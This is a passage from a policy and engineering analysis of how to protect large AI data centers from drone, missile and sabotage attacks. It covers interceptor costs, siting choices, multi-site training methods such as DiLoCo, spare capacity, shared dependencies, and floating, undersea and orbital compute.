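Fortification works best against individuals. Fences, guards, vetting and the two-person rule make it hard for an intruder or a disloyal employee to do serious damage. They do not protect power lines outside the fence or people in their homes. Opposition to data centers has already turned violent in the United States, where someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis official who had backed one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

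Small drones are harder to keep out. *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* (Trevithick, 2026) describes new Pentagon guidance for critical infrastructure, which recommends nets, tensioned cables, and concrete walls or roofs around important equipment. It also recommends camouflage, decoys and a wider security zone, which forces drones to operate from farther away and strains their batteries and control links. The guidance does not require owners to enclose a whole site. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force that issued it, had said a month earlier that "we can't field a system that will stop every drone."

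Russia is also considering camouflage for its data centers, according to *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026). Camouflage might make the most important equipment harder to pick out, though it can't hide a gigawatt campus whose address is public.

Long-range drones and cruise missiles carry much larger warheads, so nets and cables matter less and the defender needs interceptors, jamming and reinforced buildings. Brookings warns that these measures are costly and may not hold up against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of the power supply. A defense that stops 90 percent of 100 drones lets ten through. Even if it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each drone, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 100 gets through. The Gulf strikes showed how much disruption a few hits can cause.

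The proposed defenses against ballistic missiles and penetrating bombs are more capable interceptors and deep burial. The interceptors are scarce, and CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* notes that the Pentagon has bought relatively few of those designed only for ballistic missiles, which cost more and take longer to produce. Concrete on its own has a poor record against precision bombs. In 2023 General Kenneth Wilsbach, who now heads the US Air Force, explained his doubts about hardening by recalling how American bombs had gone through the roofs of Iraq's aircraft shelters. A roof that stops drones may still be worth building, because many attackers with drones lack such bombs.

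A nuclear weapon would destroy any surface campus it reached. Even missile silos, which are far stronger, became vulnerable as missiles became more accurate. Published proposals for protecting data centers contain little about this threat. The closest is a Modern War Institute article in which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College argue that a data center inside American or Chinese borders has some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. That protection presumably comes mostly from distance and the attacker's fear of retaliation, and a campus owner can do very little to increase either.

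### The equipment that stays outside

Builders can put a server hall inside a thick concrete box, but not the equipment that keeps it running. Cooling units have to release heat into the open air or into water, generators need air and an exhaust, and transformers need cooling and a connection to high-voltage lines. Walls can shield the sides of this equipment, but a sealed roof would block the airflow. To remove a gigawatt of heat using air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius, a site would have to move about 55,000 cubic meters of air a second, enough to fill 22 Olympic swimming pools.

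Owners can limit the damage from an attack by dividing power and cooling into independent systems, spacing them apart and putting blast walls between them. Even a structure that stops only fragments protects equipment from near misses.

Burial can protect chips, storage and network equipment from drones and fragments, and force an attacker to use much heavier weapons. But a buried gigawatt campus would still have to release its heat through pipes or vents to the surface and bring in power from outside. Burial therefore suits a small installation holding sensitive data or weights, which the UAE is considering, much better than an entire training campus.

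### The price of shooting down a drone

Cost estimates for a one-gigawatt campus vary widely, and the $38 billion figure from Epoch AI's *Methodology* is toward the low end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

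This comparison uses the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor fired by the American Patriot system. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors* reports a request of $12.2 billion for fiscal 2027, or about $4.4 million per missile. An Iranian Shahed-type drone costs roughly $35,000, according to Norsk Luftvern's *What Would PAC-3 ACE Do to the Cost of Patriot?* (2026).

A raid by 1,000 such drones would therefore cost the attacker $35 million. The table shows the cost of stopping it if every interceptor hits. The second row is hypothetical. The Pentagon's task force expects to offer interceptor drones for $1,000, but those are for use against small drones, and an interceptor able to stop a Shahed would probably cost more.

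| Interceptor | Cost of stopping 1,000 drones | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar | Share of a $38 billion campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE, $4.4 million | $4.4 billion | $125 | 11% |
| Cheaper interceptor, $50,000 | $50 million | $1.40 | 0.1% |

Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that a defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the loss it prevents, not with the price of the drone it shoots down. By that measure, using Patriots against drones is easy to justify, even though each shot costs far more than the drone. Bernstein puts one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with its share of the building and power equipment, at $5.9 million. A Patriot interceptor costs less than that, so saving a single rack more than pays for it, even before counting the lost work.

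That reasoning justifies each shot, but it doesn't mean the defender can afford to keep firing. About 8,700 Patriot interceptors cost as much as the campus. The same number of drones costs about $305 million, so by spending less than 1 percent of the campus's price, an attacker could force the defender to spend the full price on interceptors. The defender would also run out of missiles long before it ran out of money. Stopping 1,000 drones would use more than a third of the missiles in the Army's 2027 request, or nearly four years of purchases at the 2015–2024 average of about 270 a year.

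Norsk Luftvern makes the same point about recent wars, in which interceptors were in short supply, not launchers. Every Patriot interceptor a campus fires at drones is one fewer for ballistic missiles aimed at cities, bases or the campus itself. A sensible defense would save Patriots for the missiles that nothing cheaper can stop, and use guns, jamming and low-cost interceptors against drones. The figures leave out radars, launchers, crews and missed shots, all of which make defense more expensive. They also leave out the military and economic value of the computing, which could be much greater than the price of the equipment.

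### Remote land, military bases and existing defenses

Distance from a hostile border rules out shorter-range weapons and gives the defender more warning. It helps less when the attack starts inside the country. In 2025, for example, Ukraine covertly used small quadcopters to strike several Russian air bases at almost the same time, as Trevithick recounts.

Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of planned new data centers in the United States are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Open land leaves room for a wide security zone and makes it safer to shoot down drones. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* contrasts a battlefield, where soldiers can bring down a drone with little concern for what is below, with a packed stadium, where the interceptor or the falling drone could hurt people.

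A remote campus needs its own radars, interceptors and crews, while sites near a capital or a major base might share existing defenses. Natalie Balents counts more than 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Both are well worth defending, but they are also likely targets, and the area is full of homes.

A military base looks like a good compromise because it already has guards and restricted land. Its commander also has legal power to act against drones, and the Pentagon recently extended that power beyond the base's fence. *Army Using Private Industry for Hyperscaled Data Centers* (MilitarySpot, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US Army conditionally selected two companies to build data centers on its bases. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on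 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

But many bases have no missile defenses of their own. General James Hecker, then in charge of US air forces in Europe, said of the many allied airfields his forces could use, "I can only protect a few of them." Some bases are also close to civilians. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* notes that some possible sites at Fort Bragg, in North Carolina, are within a mile of civilian areas. The companies building these data centers may sell spare computing power commercially, and an enemy could more easily justify attacking a data center with commercial customers if it is on an army base.

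The best location therefore depends on the likely weapon. In the American interior, where small drones are a more realistic danger than missiles, remote land with a wide security zone is better. A campus in the Gulf or near Ukraine would benefit more from being inside existing defenses, even if that puts it near other targets.

### Who may shoot, and who pays

An American company can put walls and guards around its data center, but it generally can't legally bring down a drone overhead. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) says that aviation law severely limits how owners can respond, but also that few drone incidents at data centers have become public. CBS News describes a persistent gap in which private owners must secure critical sites without legal authority to act against drones.

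In April 2026 U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), which would let owners of designated high-risk sites stop drones that pose a credible threat, using federally trained staff and approved equipment. The bill would also shield owners from most lawsuits. The power to stop drones would expire in September 2031. The government would have to designate nuclear plants and key parts of the electricity grid, but data centers would be covered only if the secretary of homeland security decided to add them.

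The bill would also authorize $250 million in grants through 2031. Even if one campus received all of it, that would cover less than 1 percent of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, asked in May how the country would protect data centers that he valued at $50–75 billion each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Under the Army's plan for its bases, the companies finance, build and run the data centers at no upfront cost to taxpayers. But companies have no air defenses to protect the data centers from missiles, as Emily Harding of CSIS points out. Harding wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to give those companies faster access to intelligence. In Ukraine, cloud systems designated as critical infrastructure get priority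 for air defense and electricity, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

Harding also suggests the government could act as a backup insurer if commercial policies do not cover acts of war. Free air defense and cheap insurance would make it less risky for a company to build one enormous campus, even when several smaller sites would be safer for the country. The government could counter this by charging more to insure larger sites, or by insuring only owners who can move essential work elsewhere.

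## Can AI work be spread over many sites, and at what cost?

An owner can move essential work to another site only if the work can run there and the site has room for it. The work of serving users can easily run at another site. Training is harder to move because its chips must keep exchanging results, and few other sites may be big enough for a run that fills a whole campus.

### Serving users

A company can serve a model from ten sites by copying the weights to each one and sending each request to a site with free chips. The sites don't need to communicate with each other. If one fails, the company sends its users to the others, whose chips get busier. Distance adds little delay, because light in a fiber covers 1,000 km in about five milliseconds. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a network linking Google's 43 cloud regions and argues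 that it suits applications that use AI chips wherever they are free.

Part of training can be split across sites almost as easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the system adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so other sites can do it as long as they regularly receive the new weights. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with the training chips in one data center and the chips generating attempts in another. At first, each chip in the second data center waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When only two chips fetched the weights over the link between the data centers and passed them on to the rest, those two waited 2.5 seconds and the others much less.

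The method also works over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the INTELLECT-2 run, in which more than 800 machines or groups of machines generated attempts. Together they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a company's training compute, more of that compute can be far from the main cluster.

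### Keeping distant copies identical

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is hard to spread over many sites. Engineers usually divide it between sites by data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of training data to calculate a gradient, which lists how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and all make the same changes, so their copies stay identical. In the standard, synchronous version, no site can start the next batch until the exchange is complete. One slow part therefore leaves the other chips idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

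The time for each exchange is roughly

time = gradient size / bandwidth + 5 microseconds × distance in km

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on 3.7 million chips. The chips would be spread over 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites. In 100 days, they would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

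Epoch assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To add no more than 5 percent, or five days, to the single-site training time, the sites must complete each exchange in about a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand trillion bits). A link carrying 6 petabits a second would move it in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would need another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

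The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch extrapolated from research on smaller runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used batches of at most 63 million tokens for its V3 model. If the 10-gigawatt run had the same limit, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 0.27 seconds. An exchange taking 0.22 seconds could then lengthen training by as much as 80 percent, unless the chips kept calculating while the data traveled. This assumption is pessimistic, because larger training datasets usually allow larger batches.

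Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is about 0.5 percent of the $90 billion it allows for building the data centers, and less than 0.2 percent of the total once it adds $150 billion for servers. Real networks may cost much more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Those deals probably cover many more routes than Epoch's ring, but $10 billion would still be only about 4 percent of the total cost of Epoch's project.

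Drawbacks that are harder to measure may matter more to companies. Epoch lists extra points of failure, more complicated scheduling and checkpointing, different permit rules in each state, and the difficulty of finding skilled workers in many places. A new training method might also need more communication than the links between sites could carry. Epoch therefore expected companies to build the largest single sites they could power and to split training across sites only when they ran out of room.

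### Letting sites work alone

Sites can communicate much less if they stop keeping their copies identical. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for H steps before it shares anything. If θ is the set of weights all M sites started with and θₘ is what site m has after H steps, the sites calculate the average change

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

They treat Δ as a gradient and use it to update θ, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts the next round from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, a network of 10,000 small sites would need six times as much compute as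 one large cluster to produce an equally good model.

The original DiLoCo made all the sites wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, removes that wait. The chips are split into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. The model's weights are divided into 24 fragments. At every step, the learners send one fragment to a central synchronizer, which combines their versions, giving more influence to learners that have processed more data. It then sends back the updated fragment while the learners continue training. The synchronizer can proceed with just one learner's version, but it normally waits briefly for others. A learner that fails drops out and can later rejoin by copying the current weights from another learner.

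*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) tests the method in a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work. Conventional training reached 58 percent when it could continue without the failed chips, and 27 percent when it could not. The paper compares its 88 percent with the 27 percent, although 58 percent is the fairer baseline. Spreading the run over eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits a second, against 198 for the conventional method. In a real test, Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

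The simulated failures were random and independent, and most were brief. A missile strike would remove an entire site for months, so the 88 percent figure is a poor guide to performance under attack. More important, the surviving sites can continue without stopping to reorganize. If a run has 30 days left at eight equal sites and an attacker destroys one, the other seven need about 34 days. If the attacker destroys three, the other five need 48 days. If all the chips had been on one campus and the attacker destroyed it, the run would have stopped until the owner found another cluster.

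It is less clear how much the method reduces model quality. The Google models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training, a gap that is hard to reconcile with Epoch's factor of 1.5. This may be partly because the newer version combines the learners' work differently, which the team found improved results with many learners. Benchmark averages for small models can also hide a moderate loss of efficiency. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reported worse results from one run across three supercomputers. After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for a version trained centrally. Communication took only 6 percent of the time, and the run lost no data when sites left on four occasions. All these models were tiny by frontier standards, so a company about to spend billions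 of dollars on a training run would have reason to hesitate before using the method.

### What companies have done so far

Nvidia has published the cleanest comparison. It trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then divided the same number of chips between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Although a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, the divided run was more than 96 percent as fast as the Chicago run. But Nvidia sells the chips and network equipment for such projects, and the test used only about 3 percent as many chips as Meta's largest reported run.

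Since Llama 4, Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips spread over several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Only 11.3 percent of the traffic passed between buildings, and 99 percent of those messages arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels about 17 km through fiber in that time, so the buildings can be no farther apart than that. Meta reports high chip utilization but gives no figure. To prepare for longer distances, its engineers tested links with up to 500 km of fiber wound on spools. Meta's networks lose data packets more than 20 times as often between regions as inside a building.

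Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centers. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. It does not give the distances between the data centers, which Epoch suspects were close together. Google Cloud now advertises that it can join more than a million chips at several sites into one training cluster, but it has not reported using one that large.

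Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. It has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the wider network but has published no figure for training efficiency across it. Microsoft still trains within one site when a run fits there. *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on its models, reports that the company trained the base of a trillion-weight model on 8,192 chips in a single network.

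The three American nuclear weapons laboratories already use multi-site training for classified work. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos train models together by exchanging weights, so restricted data never leaves the laboratory that holds it.

The laboratories divided the work to protect their data, while the companies mostly want more electricity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centers. Joining two gigawatt campuses to train a larger model doesn't make either one a less valuable target, and the training run is more likely to survive an attack only if one campus can continue without the other.

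Whether training can continue after the loss of a site depends on how engineers divide the model. With data parallelism and a full copy at each site, any surviving site can continue. But Meta's standard arrangement saves memory by dividing the stored weights among chips in all the buildings, so losing one building would probably force a return to the last checkpoint. In a small test by Li and colleagues, an alternative that keeps a full copy within each group of chips was slightly slower than the standard arrangement on fast links and 6.8 percent faster on very restricted ones.

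Pipeline parallelism is more fragile than data parallelism. It puts some of the model's layers in one building and the rest in another, much as Germany divided aircraft production among scattered parts factories, and training stops if either building is lost. But it can be faster because it can send less data between buildings. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and their gradients are large compared with the intermediate results that pass between layers. With 128 experts and very restricted links, Li and colleagues found that putting the pipeline across the long connection was 49 percent faster than putting data parallelism there. An owner who wants a run to survive the loss of a site may have to give up that speed.

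### Paying for spare capacity

Even work that can move between sites needs spare capacity at the sites that survive. If the whole load must keep running after k of N equal sites are lost, it cannot exceed (N − k)/N of total capacity. The owner therefore has to buy extra capacity equal to at least k/(N − k) of the load.

An operator that plans for the loss of one of its six sites can therefore run them at five-sixths of their capacity. If three are lost, the remaining half of the capacity can carry 60 percent of that load. Protecting against a given number of losses is much cheaper with more sites.

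| Losses the owner plans for | Extra capacity, 6 sites | Extra capacity, 12 sites | Extra capacity, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 14% |

At Epoch's standard cost, the spare capacity needed to keep one gigawatt running after the loss of three sites adds $38 billion with six sites and $5.4 billion with 24. The saving assumes that the attacker can destroy only three sites in either case. If the attacker can destroy half the sites, the owner must buy twice the capacity it needs, however many sites there are.

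Companies usually plan for accidents, and by that standard one spare site seems generous. In the earlier example of six sites that fail independently, three were down at once for only about ten minutes a year. A 1 percent annual chance of a campaign of attacks that disables three sites for a month would add an average of more than seven hours of such downtime a year, about 40 times as much. Nobody can estimate the chance of war that precisely, but almost any plausible figure would add more downtime than the coincidences that the spare site was meant to cover.

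An attacker can also continue striking sites while the owner makes repairs, as Ukraine did with Yandex. If an attacker disables one site a week and each takes eight weeks to repair, eight will be out of service at any time after the first two months. An owner with 12 sites would have four still working. If repairs took four weeks instead, the owner would have eight working sites without building any new ones.

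A company could use its spare capacity for training jobs that can expand and shrink, then take the chips back for essential users after an attack. The Google team ran such a job on four learners and let it expand to as many as 16 when other chips were free. With the extra chips available for half of the computation, the run finished in 62 percent of the normal time, compared with 80 percent for the conventional method. The main drawback would be slower research during a war, a much smaller loss than leaving machines unused in peacetime. A company that already fills every site with essential work can't do this.

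### What the sites still share

Adding sites helps less if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose an owner has six sites, each with an independent 70 percent chance of surviving a campaign, and needs any three of them. The chance of keeping at least three is 93 percent. If all six also rely on one control system that the attacker has a 20 percent chance of disabling, the chance of keeping enough capacity falls to 74 percent. Dividing the same capacity among 20 sites, of which the owner needs any ten, raises that chance only to 79 percent, while keeping six sites and removing their reliance on the shared system would return it to 93 percent.

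Control software is the least visible of these dependencies. Google's Gemini 2.5 system coordinated every chip from a single program, Decoupled DiLoCo relies on its synchronizer, and the weapons laboratories combine their model weights on a central server. A hacker or a faulty update could stop all the sites at once without damaging any of them. The synchronizer needs only ordinary processors, so a distant spare would be cheap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* instead lets the learners agree only approximately on the weights and tolerates delays and broken links better. Its tests used models of up to about a billion weights. Koley and Singh describe how Google divides its long-distance network into parts with separate control systems, so that a fault in one should not spread.

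Fiber is easier to find and impossible to guard along its whole length. Epoch's 4,800 km ring would mostly follow major highways. One cut would turn it into a line, and two cuts would separate the sites into two groups. Inside a cluster, engineers protect against broken links by adding paths. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes how OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters send data over many routes at once and steer around failures. Between cities, each extra route needs its own permits and trenches. Methods like DiLoCo need so little bandwidth that the sites could fall back on ordinary commercial connections if an attacker cut the dedicated fiber.

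Power may be the hardest dependency to remove. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the AI chips at the Atlanta campus have no on-site generators or conventional battery backup because the local grid is reliable enough. Microsoft aims to have power 99.99 percent of the time, or less than an hour of outages a year. Leaving out the backup is a sensible way to save money when the threats are storms and equipment faults, but an attacker could shut down the chips by hitting a substation outside the fence. Several campuses on the same regional grid could fail together.

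Epoch's 23 sites also amount to fewer than 23 separate targets. Epoch chose them for their access to electricity, and its coordinates put two of the power plants in Georgia only about 300 meters apart and two in New Jersey about 1.1 km apart. One large warhead could destroy both plants in either pair, which leaves 21 separate locations. Many of the plants probably also rely on the same gas pipelines. After an attack, the damaged sites would compete for the same replacement transformers and chips.

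Guarding more sites also takes more people. The SL5 draft's round-the-clock two-person rule alone requires at least nine people per site, each working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. At that rate, 23 sites would need more than 200 people with the highest clearance, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit any of them. Smaller sites may also be harder for governments to monitor.

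Dispersed training with DiLoCo still conflicts with the draft's limits on data leaving a site, because the sites send a change for every weight over each full round. Pipeline parallelism would limit a thief at one site to some of the model's layers, but losing any site would stop training.

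## Can compute be kept on the move, at sea or in orbit?

Adding sites gives an attacker more targets to hit, but each site stays in one place. Submarines and missile trucks avoid that problem by moving. Companies now sell or plan data centers in shipping containers, on barges, in sealed vessels on the seabed and on satellites, though mostly to get power, cooling or land. Few of these can compute while they move. A container aboard a warship can run a model at sea, but on land it has to shut down, travel and reconnect, so it is a fixed target whenever it is working.

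### Containers and trucks

Armada, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, sells portable data centers. It lists a 20-foot container with three racks (cabinets of servers) and a 40-foot one with five. The much larger Orion has a capacity of 10 megawatts and room for 2,880 AI chips in 40 racks, according to w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*. Each Orion consists of six prefabricated modules. UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a denser university design, with up to 1.5 megawatts of computing equipment in two coupled 20-foot containers.

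Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take 100 Orions, carrying a total of 600 modules and 288,000 chips, or about 670 pairs of the UC Davis containers. Thirty-five Orions would hold as many chips as Meta used in its largest reported training run. These figures are based on design capacities rather than measurements of working units.

Power is harder to move by truck. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so one Orion at full load would need 60,000 liters a day, about two large tanker trucks. A gigawatt would need 200 tankers a day, and an attacker could follow the tankers or destroy the depot. Armada proposes taking the computers to the power instead. Plautz (2025), in *These data centers can ‘plug and play’ into power plants*, reports that crews can set up the company's megawatt-scale Leviathan in weeks and run it on "stranded" energy, which is hard to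 deliver to other customers. That makes commercial sense, but it ties the unit to a fixed power source that an attacker can find.

A steel container gives little protection against a drone, so a unit on land survives mainly by leaving before the attacker can find and hit it. If the attacker needs a week to do that and each move takes two weeks, the unit can work only one week in three, and the owner needs three times as many chips for the same output. If a move takes one day, the unit works seven days in eight and the owner needs only 14 percent more chips. A small container with its own generator might be able to move that quickly, but a six-module Orion probably could not. At Epoch AI's standard cost, keeping 10 megawatts of capacity in such containers would put about $380 million of equipment at risk.

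The US Navy has used one of Armada's containers as an intelligence server aboard a warship, according to The Washington Times (2026). Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, wants the armed forces to "stockpile AI in a box" at strategic places around the world. He says the system can warn of an approaching drone. Operators can also program it to trigger counter-drone equipment, or to erase its data while sending a copy to another unit. A rear admiral praised this kind of equipment after a 2025 exercise, but neither the Navy nor Armada gave figures for how well it works under attack.

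Copying data at the last minute would often take too long. A Shahed-type drone flies at roughly 50 meters a second, so a unit that detects one 10 kilometers away has about 200 seconds. Over a link of one gigabit a second, it could send 25 gigabytes, but sending the weights of a two-trillion-weight model would take nine hours. The other unit therefore needs to have the weights, and a recent copy of any important data, before the drone appears.

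### Ships and barges

No large floating data center was operating in late November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026). Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has nearly finished the basic design for a project in Texas that could have two 50-megawatt units. The developer, Mousterian, still needs a tenant before it can place a final order. Samsung says it could deliver in as little as 12 months. It expects the project to cost about as much as a data center on land, because cheaper Korean labor would offset a more expensive design.

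The Texas units would sit close to a riverbank and use the local grid. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Startup Mousterian Inks Deal for Its First U.S. Floating Data Center* describes a pilot moored next to existing power plants. The Next Web's *Samsung wants to float AI data centres in Texas* points out that floating data centres avoid the shortage of land and water but still depend on the Texas grid.

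A moored barge is much like a building on the bank as a target, but it can also sink. With enough warning, the owner could disconnect it and tow it perhaps 200 kilometers in a day. But Samsung is designing for rivers and places behind breakwaters, partly to avoid hurricanes, so the barge would not be safe on the open sea.

A ship that makes its own electricity could do more. In May 2026, ABS (2026), which checks ship designs against safety rules, approved in principle a 50-megawatt Samsung design with its own generators. In August, it did the same for a 200-megawatt design. Approval in principle is an early step and does not mean that a ship exists.

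A ship supplying 50 megawatts to its computers would burn 240 tonnes of fuel a day, at about 200 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is comparable to what a very large container ship burns when traveling fast. With 10,000 tonnes of fuel aboard, the ship could keep computing for about six weeks. Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take 20 such ships.

Chernicoff's *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (2026) describes other projects ranging from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts, and the startup Panthalassa is developing wave-powered units for use far offshore. According to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026), a Japanese consortium led by the shipping company NYK has chosen to begin at port quays and regards access, communications and independent power as significant technical problems farther out.

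Even if engineers solve those problems, a surface ship will be easier to find than a missile submarine. An hour after its last sighting, a ship moving at 20 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square nautical miles, and after a day the area would exceed 700,000. That would be enough to evade an attacker who relies on occasional satellite pictures, but not one who can track the ship continuously with radar satellites, aircraft or another ship. The owner would also have to defend the compute ship against air attack. A submarine would hide the chips better, but a large missile submarine has only a few tens of megawatts of propulsion power, so even all of it would run only a small data center.

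### The seabed

China has the main working examples of undersea data centers. According to Wang and Chen (2025), in *Data hubs advance digital economy*, the company Highlander plans to install 100 pods off Hainan in three phases. Highlander finished the first phase in November 2023, and an AI computing center there began operating in February 2025. MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* reports that each cabin sits 35 meters deep and holds 24 racks and up to 500 servers.

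The project's electricity supply suggests that most of the cabins are for ordinary servers. China Services Info's *Underwater data center deployed off Hainan coast* reports, citing the local power company, a total capacity of 24,000 kilovolt-amperes for all three phases. That allows an average of at most 240 kilowatts for each of 100 cabins, or 10 kilowatts a rack, compared with the 250 kilowatts a rack that an Orion allows. The AI cabins may get more than their share, but the whole Hainan project has less power than three Orions.

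Another undersea data center began full operation in May 2026, about 10 kilometers off Shanghai's Lingang area and next to an offshore wind farm. offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) puts its cost at 1.6 billion yuan, or about $228 million, and its total capacity at 24 megawatts. The original plan was to build a 2.3-megawatt demonstration and then expand it to 24 megawatts. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026), published after the opening, still describes the 24 megawatts as "planned".

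The number of servers is consistent with either full or partial use of that capacity. The site has nearly 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center*. Each would draw about 12 kilowatts if they used all 24 megawatts, which is plausible for a server with eight AI chips, or a little over one kilowatt if they used only 2.3 megawatts, which is more typical of an ordinary server. The price fits the larger capacity better, but only if it leaves out most of the computing equipment. Spread over 24 megawatts, it comes to $9.5 million a megawatt, compared with the $12 million that Epoch AI allows for everything except servers and networks.

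The companies developing the site say that its design cuts electricity use by 22.8 percent and that it uses only about 1.15 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. The savings are believable because seawater is an excellent coolant, but they are little guide to whether the site would survive an attack.

Being underwater should protect the servers from small drones and flying fragments, but the sites are in known locations, in shallow water near shore. offshoreWIND.biz gives Lingang's depth as 10 meters and Tom's Hardware gives 35. Divers and underwater drones can easily reach either depth, and water carries the shock of an explosion much better than air does. According to Lin-gang Special Area, submarine cables carry both power and data for undersea centers. An attacker could cut the cable, or hit the turbines and equipment above the surface, without touching the servers.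 Underwater sound is also a threat. The University of Florida's *Underwater data centers are the future* describes tests in which it disrupted hard drives.

Repairs to an underwater data center would be slow because crews might have to lift an entire module to the surface. Microsoft faced the same problem with Project Natick, its trial of servers in sealed capsules off California and Scotland. Fewer servers failed than on land, but Microsoft did not turn the project into a commercial service. A lower failure rate saves money in peacetime, but after an attack it matters much less than being able to reach and replace parts easily.

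### Orbit

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million orbital data centers, a project SpaceX calls Starmind. According to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, the license requires only one satellite by November 2033. He expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales once worked for Viasat, which opposed the license, but the deadline is a term of the license rather than his opinion.

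Others also plan to put compute in orbit. Google has ordered a launch from Blue Origin for its Suncatcher satellites, according to Jewett's *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026). Starcloud, which put a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in 2025, has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites, according to Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Starcloud’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026). China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body computing constellation in May 2025 and plans about 2,800. On December 1, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026).

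Sunlight can provide the power, but a satellite has no air or water to carry away the heat, so it has to radiate it. The amount it can radiate is

heat = ε × σ × A × T⁴

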